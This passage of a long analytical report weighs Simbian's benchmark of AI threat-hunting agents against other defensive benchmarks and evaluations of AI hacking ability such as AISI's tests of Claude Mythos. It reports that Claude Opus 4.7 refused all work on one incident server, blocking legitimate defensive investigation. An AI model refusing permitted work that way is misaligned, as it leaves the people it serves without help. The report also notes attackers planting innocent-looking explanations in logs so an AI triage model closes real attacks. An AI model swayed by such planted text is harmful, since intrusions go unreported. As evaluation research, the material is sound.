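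The last reason Vision IAS gives is that the models had trouble with subtle techniques, and the scores by tactic offer some support for this. Opus 4.6 scored 25% on Collection, where an attacker who opens documents and copies them to a folder can look like someone doing office work. It scored 63% on Resource Development, which means preparing for an attack, for example by acquiring hacking tools or registering a website. Most of that happens outside the victim's network, so a Windows log would contain few signs of it. Those signs may be obvious, such as the name of a well-known hacking tool, so the 63% may rest on a small number of easy events.

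Neither Jacobs nor Vision IAS gives figures for how often each problem occurred, and the scores alone cannot supply them.

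## Whether the failure belongs to the models or to the bare setup

Simbian ran its 11 models in a very simple system, so the low scores could come from the models, the system or both. The same model can power either a bare agent that only runs searches or a commercial product that also keeps notes, follows procedures and checks its findings. Companies that want AI in their security operations center usually buy such a product.

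### What the bare setup left out

In a ReAct loop, the model alone decides what to search for, which results matter and when to stop. Simbian argues that a harness should take over some of these decisions. Black Hat MEA lists the parts Simbian considers missing, including information about users and machines, "deterministic retrieval" (searches that run the same way every time) and checks that keep the agent testing its ideas.

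The invented hunt on PC-14 and PC-03 shows what these parts could do. In that hunt, the agent submitted only two of the five malicious events.

A harness might give the agent information about users and machines, for example that PC-14 belongs to an accountant who never uses PowerShell, and that PC-03 belongs to an administrator whose password works on every other computer. The PowerShell event would then look more suspicious, and the agent would have a reason to check the other computers next.

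The harness could start every hunt by searching for the same things, such as new scheduled tasks, new user accounts and programs reading LSASS memory. These searches would find the password theft on PC-03 even if the agent never connected it to the invoice. They might also find unrelated attacks in the same campaign.

An agent in a bare loop can usually reread its earlier steps, but it may lose track of one row among hundreds. A harness could keep a separate list of suspicious events with their exact timestamps, which would have included all five events.

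The harness could keep the hunt going until the agent had submitted or ruled out everything on the list and searched for each tactic. That would help with both the missing flags and the early stopping.

A better model might keep good notes and check its work without help, but no model can know who uses PC-14 unless someone tells it. Even a good harness could have supplied little of that kind of information in Simbian's test, because the logs didn't come from a real organization.

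### The case for a harness

Kumar told MSSP Alert that the models "failed miserably out of the box" and that the industry must learn to add "outside intelligence" to them. The reported failures support this, because many seem to come from poor method rather than a lack of knowledge. LLMs can explain credential theft well, but some of the agents stopped too soon or apparently saw malicious events and didn't submit them.

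Infosec Conferences' *Why LLMs Fail in the SOC* (2026), the listing for Simbian's June webinar, names further problems, including "saying-not-doing" and "mental math failures". Ordinary software could catch both by checking whether an agent made the submission it announced and by doing the arithmetic itself. If most of the failures are like these, companies could get useful threat hunting from existing models.

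Simbian profits if customers believe this. In March 2026, a month before publishing the benchmark, it launched a platform built around a store of customer information that its agents share. The store includes past decisions and what normal activity looks like, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Simbian launches AI platform for unified cyber ops* (2026). Experiments by people who don't sell harnesses are therefore especially useful.

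### What happened when outsiders added structure

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* used a test called CyberTeam to compare a structured workflow with open-ended reasoning in 11 models. Eight were general models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and three were small models specialized in security. In the open-ended versions, a model received worked examples, reasoned step by step or explored several lines of reasoning. In the structured version, it worked through a chain of tasks, such as identifying the attacker before recommending a response, and had nine modules for jobs like extracting names and looking up outside information.

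The researchers scored five tasks at the end of this chain, including recommending a response plan and writing code to fix a flaw. The structured version beat the best open-ended method in all 55 combinations of model and task, by 0.5 to 23.9 percentage points and about 9 on average. GPT-5.1 improved from 77.6% to 88.7% at writing fixes, but only from 90.5% to 92.7% at recommending response plans.

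Some of this gain may come from better information rather than better procedure. When the researchers removed the lookup module, GPT-5.1's score for response plans fell to 61.9%, well below its score with plain step-by-step reasoning. CyberTeam's models also worked mostly from written threat information and did not have to search a large database of logs. The experiment supports adding structure in general, but a gain of 9 points would not bring Opus 4.6 close to 50% flag recall.

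In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov found a much larger effect on a task with real logs. They gave four inexpensive models logs from a web server under attack and an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". In their workflow, the model chose from a few prepared searches and could add one of its own. It then summarized the results and either gave a verdict or asked for one more round of searching. The models identified 93% of malicious cases on average with the workflow and none without it, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*.

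That comparison exaggerates what a harness would add to Simbian's agents, because they could already search the logs, while the models without the workflow saw only a summary. The workflow's instructions also told the models to look for repeated login failures and scanning, which were part of the only attack in the test. The caution also had a drawback, since GPT-5-mini caught every malicious case but labeled every harmless one "uncertain".

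#### The closest comparison

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the setup. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, with the same search tools, in several agent designs, including a ReAct loop. An agent had to dismiss each alert or pass it to a human analyst. The five simple designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that came from attacks, while a more structured system called AIDA missed 3.1%.

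The investigation records help explain the gap. When none of its searches returned anything, the ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. It treated empty results as evidence that nothing had happened, although it may have searched in the wrong place. Before dismissing an alert, AIDA requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation.

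In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. But most of the benefit seems to come from the first agent and the software that runs its searches and records the results. On a sample of 300 alerts, the first agent and this software alone had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.917 out of 1. The full system scored 0.952, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

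Extra checking also made results worse in one of the simple designs, where GPT-4.1 wrote questions to verify its verdict and then reconsidered it. This corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong. A check before stopping therefore helps only if it is well designed, for example by making the agent look for new evidence.

The choice of model still mattered a great deal, because a good harness could not make up for a model's inability to use it. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five other models, F1 ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size.

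These results make it likely that Simbian's bare loop held its models back, but they do not show by how much. An alert gives an agent a starting point, whereas Simbian's agents had to find their own. The attacks were also much less varied than Simbian's, with 220 of the 225 attack alerts coming from two kinds of web scanning.

Harnesses can also matter in attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live test network, until a cheap harness enabled other models to match it.

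### Simbian's 2025 leaderboard

Simbian also used a harness in its AI SOC LLM Leaderboard of June 2025, which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models worked with real SOC tools in a lab that imitated a company's network, according to Security Boulevard's *Simbian Advances the AI Frontier With Industry’s First Benchmark* (2025). Security Today's *First LLM Benchmark Provides Vendors and SOC Teams Needed Guidance* (2025) reports that the 100 attack scenarios had known answers and were based on the past behavior of real groups, such as the extortion gang Lapsus$.

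Simbian said the models' scores of 61% to 67% depended on a solid framework that broke the investigation into clearly defined tasks. The company's own AI SOC Agent supplied that framework.

The models' scores were close together, which might mean that the framework accounted for much of their performance. But Simbian did not report a run without the framework, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much it helped. Simbian also found little difference between standard models and those that reason at length before answering. Cisco Talos, the security research group, later tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on a log analysis task and also found that more reasoning often cost more without improving the result.

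The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because the same work could score well on one test and badly on the other. The clear report in the invented hunt, for example, would help in an alert investigation but did not raise the agent's 40% flag recall. The 2026 test also removed the alert, the framework and the division into smaller tasks, and it used different models, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the missing harness alone.

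### The claim of 95% accuracy

As evidence that a harness solves the problem, Kumar says Simbian has reached "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments on cyber defense SecOps" (security operations). The press release does not identify the task, the number of cases or who decided which answers were right.

The 95% figure probably describes alert investigation. When Simbian launched its platform in March 2026, the AI SOC Agent was on general sale, but the Threat Hunt Agent was still in private preview for selected customers. The figure could include some of those customers' hunts, but Simbian had far more opportunity to measure its work on alerts.

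"Accuracy" usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. It can be high even when a system misses many attacks, because most alerts are harmless. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, the best of the simple designs missed 40.4% of attack alerts but was right about 92.6% of all alerts. In a second scenario, only 20 of 337 alerts came from attacks, so a system that dismissed every alert would have been 94% accurate.

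The effect is even stronger in a log database. Suppose an agent searches 100,000 records, 159 of them malicious, and submits seven correct flags and no wrong ones. Its flag recall is 4.4%, about the same as Opus 4.6's average, but its accuracy is 99.8% because it did not flag any of the harmless records.

Simbian may have meant something more demanding, such as finding 95% of attacks. That would be hard to establish in a customer's network, where nobody has a complete list of the attacks. An intrusion that both the software and the customer's analysts missed would not count as an error.

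Simbian's June 2025 announcement reports a different 95%: its SOC agent outperformed 95% of more than 100 analysts in a contest. This figure ranks the agent against people, and an agent could rank that high with many wrong answers if the analysts gave more. Neither 95% figure can be compared with 4.49% flag recall, so neither shows that Simbian's harness would pass the company's test.

### The experiment that could settle it

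The most direct evidence would be a score for Simbian's own Threat Hunt Agent on the Cyber Defense Benchmark. Neither the April press release nor the June webinar listing gives one or reports a run with more than 50 queries.

The webinar listing suggests that Simbian tested another model, because it lists 12 models and 858 runs, with no passes. But testing 11 models three times on each of the 26 campaigns takes exactly 858 runs, so that total may not include the twelfth model. The listing does not name that model or describe a new setup.

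A proper experiment would run at least two models, such as Opus 4.6 and a much newer one, both in the bare loop and in a full harness, with the same campaigns and query limit. If Opus 4.6 went from 4% flag recall to 60% with the harness, the bare setup would explain most of its failure. If Opus 4.6 reached only 10% with the harness, while the newer model reached 60% in the bare loop, the failure would be mostly due to the older model. Removing one part of the harness at a time would show which parts helped.

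The experiment would also need a version of the harness with no LLM, because fixed searches copied from the Sigma rules could find most of the flags by themselves. The result would then look like a success for AI defense even if the model contributed almost nothing. For a fair test, whoever builds the harness should not see the test campaigns beforehand, and the scoring should count false alarms.

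This would not cost much. At $17.98 a run, three runs of all 26 campaigns with Opus 4.6 would cost about $1,400. Even if a harness made each run five times as expensive, they would cost about $7,000.

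## What other tests of AI defenders have found

Most other tests of AI defenders have given much higher scores than Simbian's, sometimes to the same models. Jacobs reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only about 2% of malicious events in Simbian's test. In *LEGION*, the test most like Simbian's, the same model's searches returned 76% of attack events.

Those percentages count different things, and almost every other test also gives the model a head start, such as an alert about one employee, a short stretch of log that contains the attack, or a question that reveals that an attack took place. Simbian's agents received only a general briefing. None of the tests below makes agents hunt for attacks with so little guidance, so they cannot confirm or overturn Simbian's result, but they show which parts of a defender's job models already handle well.

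### Following an attack through a large database

Researchers at Legion Security, another company in the field, published *LEGION* in November 2026. Their agents search a much larger SQLite database than Simbian's, with about 600,000 events from a simulated healthcare company of some 300 employees. A second simulated company has more than 2 million events. The simulator gives each employee regular habits and adds harmless events that look like attacks, such as someone signing in from a foreign country on a business trip.

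The software then hides an attack in this activity. Of the 74 attack templates, 4 take minutes, 44 take hours and 26 take several days.

Each investigation begins with an alert. In one example, a named employee received a suspicious email at a given time, and the agent has to find out how far the problem goes. The agent can start with that employee's records and follow the attacker from there.

The researchers score both the search and the final report. Event recall is the share of attack events that came up in the agent's searches, even if the agent never mentioned them. Another AI model checks how many of the expected conclusions the report contains. The researchers reviewed 100 of these judgments and agreed with 98. They also compare the report's indicators, which are traces such as the attacker's IP and email addresses, with a list of correct ones.

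Most of the runs used GPT-5.5, in five agent designs. It found 89% to 97% of the events, and its reports contained 91% to 96% of the expected conclusions. It also found 82% to 88% of the indicators, but only 61% to 72% of those it listed were correct.

One of the five designs was a ReAct loop, like Simbian's. The table gives the results for that design at the healthcare company.

| Model | Attack events its searches turned up | Expected conclusions in its report | Listed indicators that were correct |
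|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 92% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 84% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 87% | 61% |

GPT-5.5 had five runs at each attack and the other models had one, so small differences between them mean little.

A ReAct loop therefore doesn't always fail, although this one had better tools than Simbian's, including ready-made searches for things like risky sign-ins. Without those searches, GPT-5.5 had only SQL queries and a threat intelligence service, and its event recall in the loop fell modestly, from 91% to 84%.

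The threat intelligence service is a bigger advantage. An agent can use it to check whether an internet address is malicious, and the answers come from the simulator's record of the attacks. The service can also return a list of known malicious indicators. A real service would often have no record of an address an attacker set up last week. The researchers limited the service's answers in one experiment but did not remove it, so the same agents would probably score lower in a real company.

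#### Seeing an event and reporting it

Event recall counts everything an agent's searches return, while Simbian's flag recall counts only the events the agent submits. This could explain much of the gap between the two tests. Opus 4.6 may have seen 71% of the malicious events in one of Simbian's campaigns, which is close to the 75% the newer Opus 4.7 reached in *LEGION*.

One campaign is weak evidence, and the figure is uncertain. But if the figure is right, agents in both tests saw most of an attack, and Simbian's scores were much lower because its agents had to list every event.

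#### What the agents missed

The agents did worst on slow attacks in which no single event looks wrong. In one, an attacker spends weeks in a company's email and eventually redirects a payment. Event recall ranged from 37% to 76%. In another, an employee who is about to resign downloads many company files, and event recall was between 50% and 66%. The employee is allowed to open all of them, so the agent has to notice that the total is unusual for that person.

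False indicators are the other main weakness. About four in ten of the indicators that Opus 4.7 listed were wrong, as were more than half of those from GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that automatically blocked every address on such a list could cut off its own customers.

The amount of ordinary activity made little difference. Tripling the number of harmless events that resemble attacks lowered GPT-5.5's event recall from 91% to 90%, and tripling the total number of events lowered it to 89%. This is a reason to doubt that the models did badly on Simbian's test because its databases were large. However, an alert that names one employee lets an agent ignore most other records, which Simbian's agents could not do.

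### Judging logs that someone has already selected

An agent can do badly because it never finds the right records or because it misjudges them. Giving the agent the records is one way to separate these causes. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Chicago, Google and the University of California, Berkeley did this in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, which introduces a test called AuditBench.

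The models read slices of Linux and Windows logs, most covering 20 seconds to ten minutes. They had four tasks: deciding whether the activity was an attack, and finding where an attacker had kept access to a computer, moved to another computer or stolen data. For the last three, they had to identify the specific event, including its time.

The researchers recorded 25 of the 51 scenarios themselves and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large set of logs from a DARPA exercise.

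| Task | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an attack | 5 of 5 | 12 | 5 of 5 | 116 |
| Find how the attacker kept access | 3 of 4 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 34 |
| Find moves to other computers | 1 of 19 | 3 | 6 of 19 | 33 |
| Find stolen data | 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored perfectly at recognizing attacks, but that means little because it also called 80% of the harmless log blocks malicious. GPT-5 mislabeled 8% of them.

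The result in the third row is the closest in these tests to Simbian's low scores. GPT-5, which Simbian also tested, found 1 of 19 moves between computers, or 5%. It was given every relevant line and didn't have to search, so this was a failure of judgment. The 19 moves came from five scenarios, so GPT-5 missed every move in at least four of them.

GPT-5 seldom reported a move at all, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reported many more and was usually wrong. GPT-5 may also have left out doubtful events in Simbian's test, which would have lowered its flag recall.

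When the models identified an attack correctly, their explanations were mostly accurate. Many of the false alarms came from unusual file or program names and bursts of activity. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may do better on every task.

### Deciding whether an alert is real

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, so sorting alerts is an obvious job for AI. It is also easier than an open hunt, because the agent knows what to look at and has to make a yes-or-no decision.

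Amazon Web Services tested its own agent on cyber defense in April 2026. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed 129 patterns from the company's records of past security incidents, with variations, in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. This produced 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, 794 cases in all. The agent had to tell the attacks from the false alarms and find evidence that was not in the alert.

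The agent recognized 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts recognize 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those estimates come from everyday work under time pressure, not from analysts attempting the same cases. The paper does not name the model the agent uses.

Some of the paper's totals do not match its breakdown by type of attack. The breakdown implies that the agent dismissed about 69% of false alarms, which would put it just below the human range. The discrepancy is larger for depth of investigation. The paper's total is that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases, but the highest figure for any single type is 61.2%, so the total cannot be right. Weighting the types by their number of cases gives about 45%.

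The figures for the share of expected new findings that the agent made also conflict. The paper reports 41.9%, but the breakdown implies about 34%. On either figure, the agent was much better at deciding that something was wrong than at uncovering everything that had happened.

The agent did worst with malicious files, where it dismissed only 48% of false alarms and made 18% of the expected new findings. This was partly because it used logs from CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, which does not show which programs run on a computer. Simbian's agents, by contrast, had detailed records from Windows computers but none from the cloud.

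A more recent study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), used one of the newest models. It simulated a large technology company modeled on Google, with about 415,000 log events a day. Conventional software flagged suspicious activity, and a language model then decided which alerts to close.

When the model could close alerts freely, it closed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Attackers could make this worse by writing innocent explanations into parts of the logs they controlled. Canale then built a system that sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and let Gemini 4 judge only the rest. The system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and Gemini 4 closed none of the 25 attacks it judged. In three further simulations, the system found 57% of attacks, and Gemini 4 closed four attacks.

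The conventional software deserves most of the credit for that result, so it is weaker evidence for harnesses than it seems. In the first set of simulations, 80% of the detected attacks came to people's attention regardless of what Gemini 4 decided. The system also found only 17% of attacks of types Canale hadn't used to tune it, which is a serious limit for threat hunting.

### Answering questions about a known attack

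Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench is the main example of guided investigation, in which agents search logs to answer set questions.

Microsoft (2025) builds the questions from a graph of each incident. The graph links each alert to everything it involves, such as user accounts and internet addresses. Suppose an alert about a stolen password and another about a strange download both involve the same laptop. A question could describe the first alert and ask for the internet address in the second. The agent would have to find the laptop in the logs and work out what else happened on it. The graph shows the route to the answer, so graders can look at an agent's strategy as well as its final answer.

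Current models do well at this kind of work, as Claude Opus 4.8's score of 93.9% in Kassianik and colleagues' tests showed.

Alias Robotics, a company that sells security AI, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 79.1% on the attack-investigation part of Locked Shields 2026, a large international cyber defense exercise. A human team scored 80% after 72 hours of work. Opus 4.6 had a flag recall of 4.49% in Simbian's test.

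The comparison includes only one human team and appears on a page promoting the company's own small model, which scored 56%. Still, the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well Anthropic's model did. If the figures are right, Opus 4.6 can investigate an attack about as well as a team of experts in some conditions, so a lack of security knowledge cannot fully explain its low score in Simbian's test.

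### Cleaning up after a break-in

After finding an intruder, defenders also have to remove whatever the intruder left behind. *SecRespond*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, examined this task.

The researchers broke into ten of their own cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received the copy, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. They tested 23 models, all in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness for AI agents.

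Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, such as finding a particular malicious program. Each was worth up to three points for detecting the problem and two for planning the repair. Three AI models graded the reports, and on a sample, their scores closely matched a human expert's.

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
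| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| Median of all 23 models | 68.4% | 45.9% |

Opus 4.7's figures leave out one server because the model refused every request to investigate it. The attack there used a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the model's safeguards apparently treated the request as dangerous. A company relying on Opus 4.7 would have received no help with that incident.

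No model achieved complete detection and a complete repair plan on any of the ten servers. This result resembles Simbian's "all failed", but the standard is very demanding. Each server has 28 checkpoints on average. A model with a 95% chance of full marks on each checkpoint would get full marks on all 28 only about one time in four, if the chances were independent. The agents wrote repair plans but did not carry them out, so the test does not show whether the repairs would have worked.

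The researchers arranged for only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions to trigger alerts, so finding the rest required a small threat hunt on a single computer. The models usually investigated what the alerts pointed to and then stopped, so they missed other actions.

The AI defenders detected an average of 75.4% of malicious programs, files and network addresses, and 58.8% of the hidden changes that let an attacker return. A conventional scanner detected 43.6% of the first group and 2.1% of the second.

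The repair plans had a similar weakness. The models typically recommended deleting the malicious program but not changing the stolen passwords or checking that the website still worked afterward. Following such a plan might let the attacker back in.

The researchers gave some models a written guide based on how professional responders work, without any information about the ten servers, and it helped a great deal. GPT-5.4's score for its repair plan on one server rose from 26% to 83%, and Opus 4.7's detection of the attacker's ways back in rose from 68% to 88%. But the guide lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server, possibly because the model stopped when it reached the end of the guide. These results support Simbian's argument for harnesses, though a checklist can also lead a model to stop looking too soon.

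### Finding flaws before an attacker does

The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, measures how well models find and fix flaws in software, a kind of cyber defense that doesn't involve catching intruders. The models work from source code, and no task requires them to build a working attack.

The index has three parts. The first has 120 tasks, in which a model checks an open-source program for a described type of weakness and repairs it without breaking anything else. In the second, the model looks for flaws that experts have already confirmed. The third has 131 tasks, in which the model must find, reproduce and fix a memory error. Two of the three task sets are private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

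A high score on this index would not contradict Simbian's result, because a model could find every flaw in a company's software and still miss an intruder who signed in with a stolen password. Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response, which would be closer to what Simbian tested.

GreyNoise, a company that tracks attacks across the internet, launched an index in November 2026 that is closer to Simbian's test. It tests 46 models on 145 problems in writing detection rules and investigating attacks. In some problems, the model returns a list of evidence, which GreyNoise checks against recorded data. This resembles Simbian's scoring, although GreyNoise's data comes from systems exposed to the internet rather than from inside a company's network.

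### Whether Simbian's test was the first

The headline of Simbian's press release wrongly calls its test the "world's first" cyber defense benchmark. Simbian had already released a leaderboard in June 2025, which it also announced as a first.

Simbian's narrower claim is that no earlier benchmark combined real attack telemetry with an agentic format, in which the model chooses its own actions. ExCyTIn-Bench is the clearest counterexample. Its agents choose their own SQL queries, and Microsoft described it in October 2025 as using "authentic security data". Begimher and colleagues also had an agent investigate logs from attacks that Amazon carried out in real cloud accounts. Their paper is dated April 15, 2026, six days before Simbian posted its own.

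The attacks in these earlier tests were staged, but so were the attacks in the recordings Simbian used. A definition of "real" that excluded the earlier tests for that reason would also exclude Simbian's.

In both of the earlier tests, the agent starts from an alert or a question, and CyberTeam relies mostly on written threat information. Among the benchmarks discussed here, Simbian's may be the only one that makes an agent search raw logs without a starting point and submit every malicious event. That combination makes the test useful, but it also means that scores from the other benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

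### Which defensive tasks models do well

Four models have scores that make the contrast between the tests especially clear.

| Model | Simbian: events flagged | *SecRespond*: problems detected | *LEGION*: events its searches turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 78.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not published | 79.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% | 54.8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | 57.4% | Not tested |

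Models do well at working out what happened when they have a lead to follow. They can recognize most attacks behind an alert, search a large database for related activity and explain an attack accurately. Opus 4.6 may match a good human team at some of these tasks.

AI defenders do much worse when they have to find everything. The agent in Begimher and colleagues' test recognized nearly every attack but made well under half of the expected new findings. In *SecRespond*, models found the malicious program but overlooked the attacker's other ways in. Simbian's scoring heavily penalizes such omissions.

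AI defenders are also consistently weak against attacks that resemble ordinary work. Collection was Opus 4.6's weakest reported tactic in Simbian's test, and the agents in *LEGION* also struggled with people who downloaded files they were allowed to open. The two tests used different data and scoring, so the weakness probably isn't a result of how Simbian designed its test.

Models differ so much in how well they control false alarms that no general verdict is possible. The best model also depends on the task. Antipov (2026) reports in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* ("GPT-6 went on the attack, Claude took up defense") that the networking company Cisco tested models and found GPT-6 better at breaking in and other models better at investigating and repairing.

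For a SOC, this makes AI much more promising for investigating alerts than for hunting for threats on its own. An agent that follows a good lead can save an analyst hours even if it misses some events. But when an agent searches without a lead and reports nothing, the analyst still has little reason to believe the network is clean.

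## Whether the models are better than most humans at attacking

Kumar credited the claim about attack to Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, three weeks before Simbian's press release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program should prevent, and exploiting it means turning it into a working attack.

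Kumar's version, that Mythos does better than most humans on cyberattacks, weakens the comparison with people, because beating most humans is much easier than beating all but the most skilled. It also widens the task, because an intruder may have to cross an unfamiliar network and locate valuable data after exploiting a flaw, and one with a stolen password may not need a flaw at all.

Anthropic's sentence is about "AI models" in general, which may explain how the claim came to include the 11 models Simbian tested. News Mobile paraphrases it as being about advanced systems, including those from "companies like Anthropic". But nearly all the evidence in Anthropic's announcement concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported a substantial gap between Mythos Preview and its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came first in Simbian's test.

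### What "better than most humans" could mean

Most people have never tried to break into a computer, so a model that solved one beginner's exercise would literally be better at attacking than most humans. The claim matters more if "humans" means people who work in security.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its shorter attack tasks by the experience they typically require. The table shows the 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison from mid-2026.

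| Level | Experience a task typically requires | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

These levels describe how hard the tasks are, not how well people did, so a model that solves most of the practitioner tasks has not necessarily beaten most practitioners.

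A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. In its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos, Epoch AI lists some benchmarks that report how often a single attempt succeeds and others that give credit if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI's tests on its own simulated networks give credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would get credit 81% of the time if the attempts were independent.

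Which rule is fairer depends on the attack. Someone studying a copy of a program at home can fail 15 times without anyone knowing, but an intruder in a company's network may get caught after the first mistake.

### Anthropic's evidence about people

The main evidence in Anthropic's announcement is that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

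The model clearly found flaws that many skilled people had missed. But this list covers only its successes, and a fair comparison would also count the flaws that people found and the model missed.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws was harder to measure because companies had also started spending much more to look for them.

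Users had mixed opinions of Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it did not find any new kinds of flaw. In curl, a download program that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The 2025 security competitions in which Claude often placed in the top 25% are more direct evidence, because people and the model faced the same challenges. People who enter such contests usually know something about security, so beating most of them is much harder than beating most humans. However, those competitions involved an earlier Claude model.

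### What AISI found in April 2026

AISI, which has no model to sell, tested Mythos Preview in April. Part of its evaluation used capture-the-flag tasks, where the flags are hidden pieces of text, whereas Simbian's flags are timestamps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in an average of 73% of single attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

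Each of these tasks tests only one skill. To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and never finished.

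Ten attempts are too few to estimate Mythos Preview's success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it is 30%, an attacker who could try three times would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time.

How the model compares with people depends on their skill. AISI's 20-hour estimate assumes an expert who finishes the attack, and a model that finishes three times in ten is less reliable than that expert. Someone with two years' experience might never finish, in which case the model is better. AISI only estimated the human time, so its evaluation doesn't show where the model falls between those two people.

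Mythos Preview also failed at first to complete Cooling Tower, another AISI network, which imitates industrial equipment and the office computers connected to it. It got stuck in the office part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners later finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

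#### Nobody was defending the network

The networks AISI used in April had no active defenders and lacked security software that many companies use. AISI also did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

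This also affects the comparison with humans, because a skilled intruder may work slowly to avoid attention, and the test gave no credit for that skill. A SOC might have stopped a noisy attack at the fifth step, however good the attacker was at the remaining 27 steps.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, also want tests with active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says that capture-the-flag tests may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models.

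### How good the models in Simbian's test were

AISI ran only one of the seven models Simbian is known to have tested, Opus 4.6, on The Last Ones in April. It completed an average of 16 steps, far more than most people could. But the steps differ in difficulty, so completing half of them doesn't necessarily mean doing half the work. If success means finishing the job, Opus 4.6 failed at attack as well as at defense.

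Opus 4.6 did better on a narrower task. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, in which a model reads a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash. Opus 4.6 scored 74%, according to Epoch AI. A crash confirms that a flaw exists but usually doesn't give the attacker control of the computer. In Anthropic's own tests, models before Mythos Preview could rarely gain that control, while Mythos Preview often did.

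For the other models, the evidence is mostly indirect:

- **GPT-5.** Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.4, averaged fewer steps than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, so GPT-5 probably would have too.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, completed none of the attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview completed 29%.
- **DeepSeek 3.2.** The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for attack when it came out.

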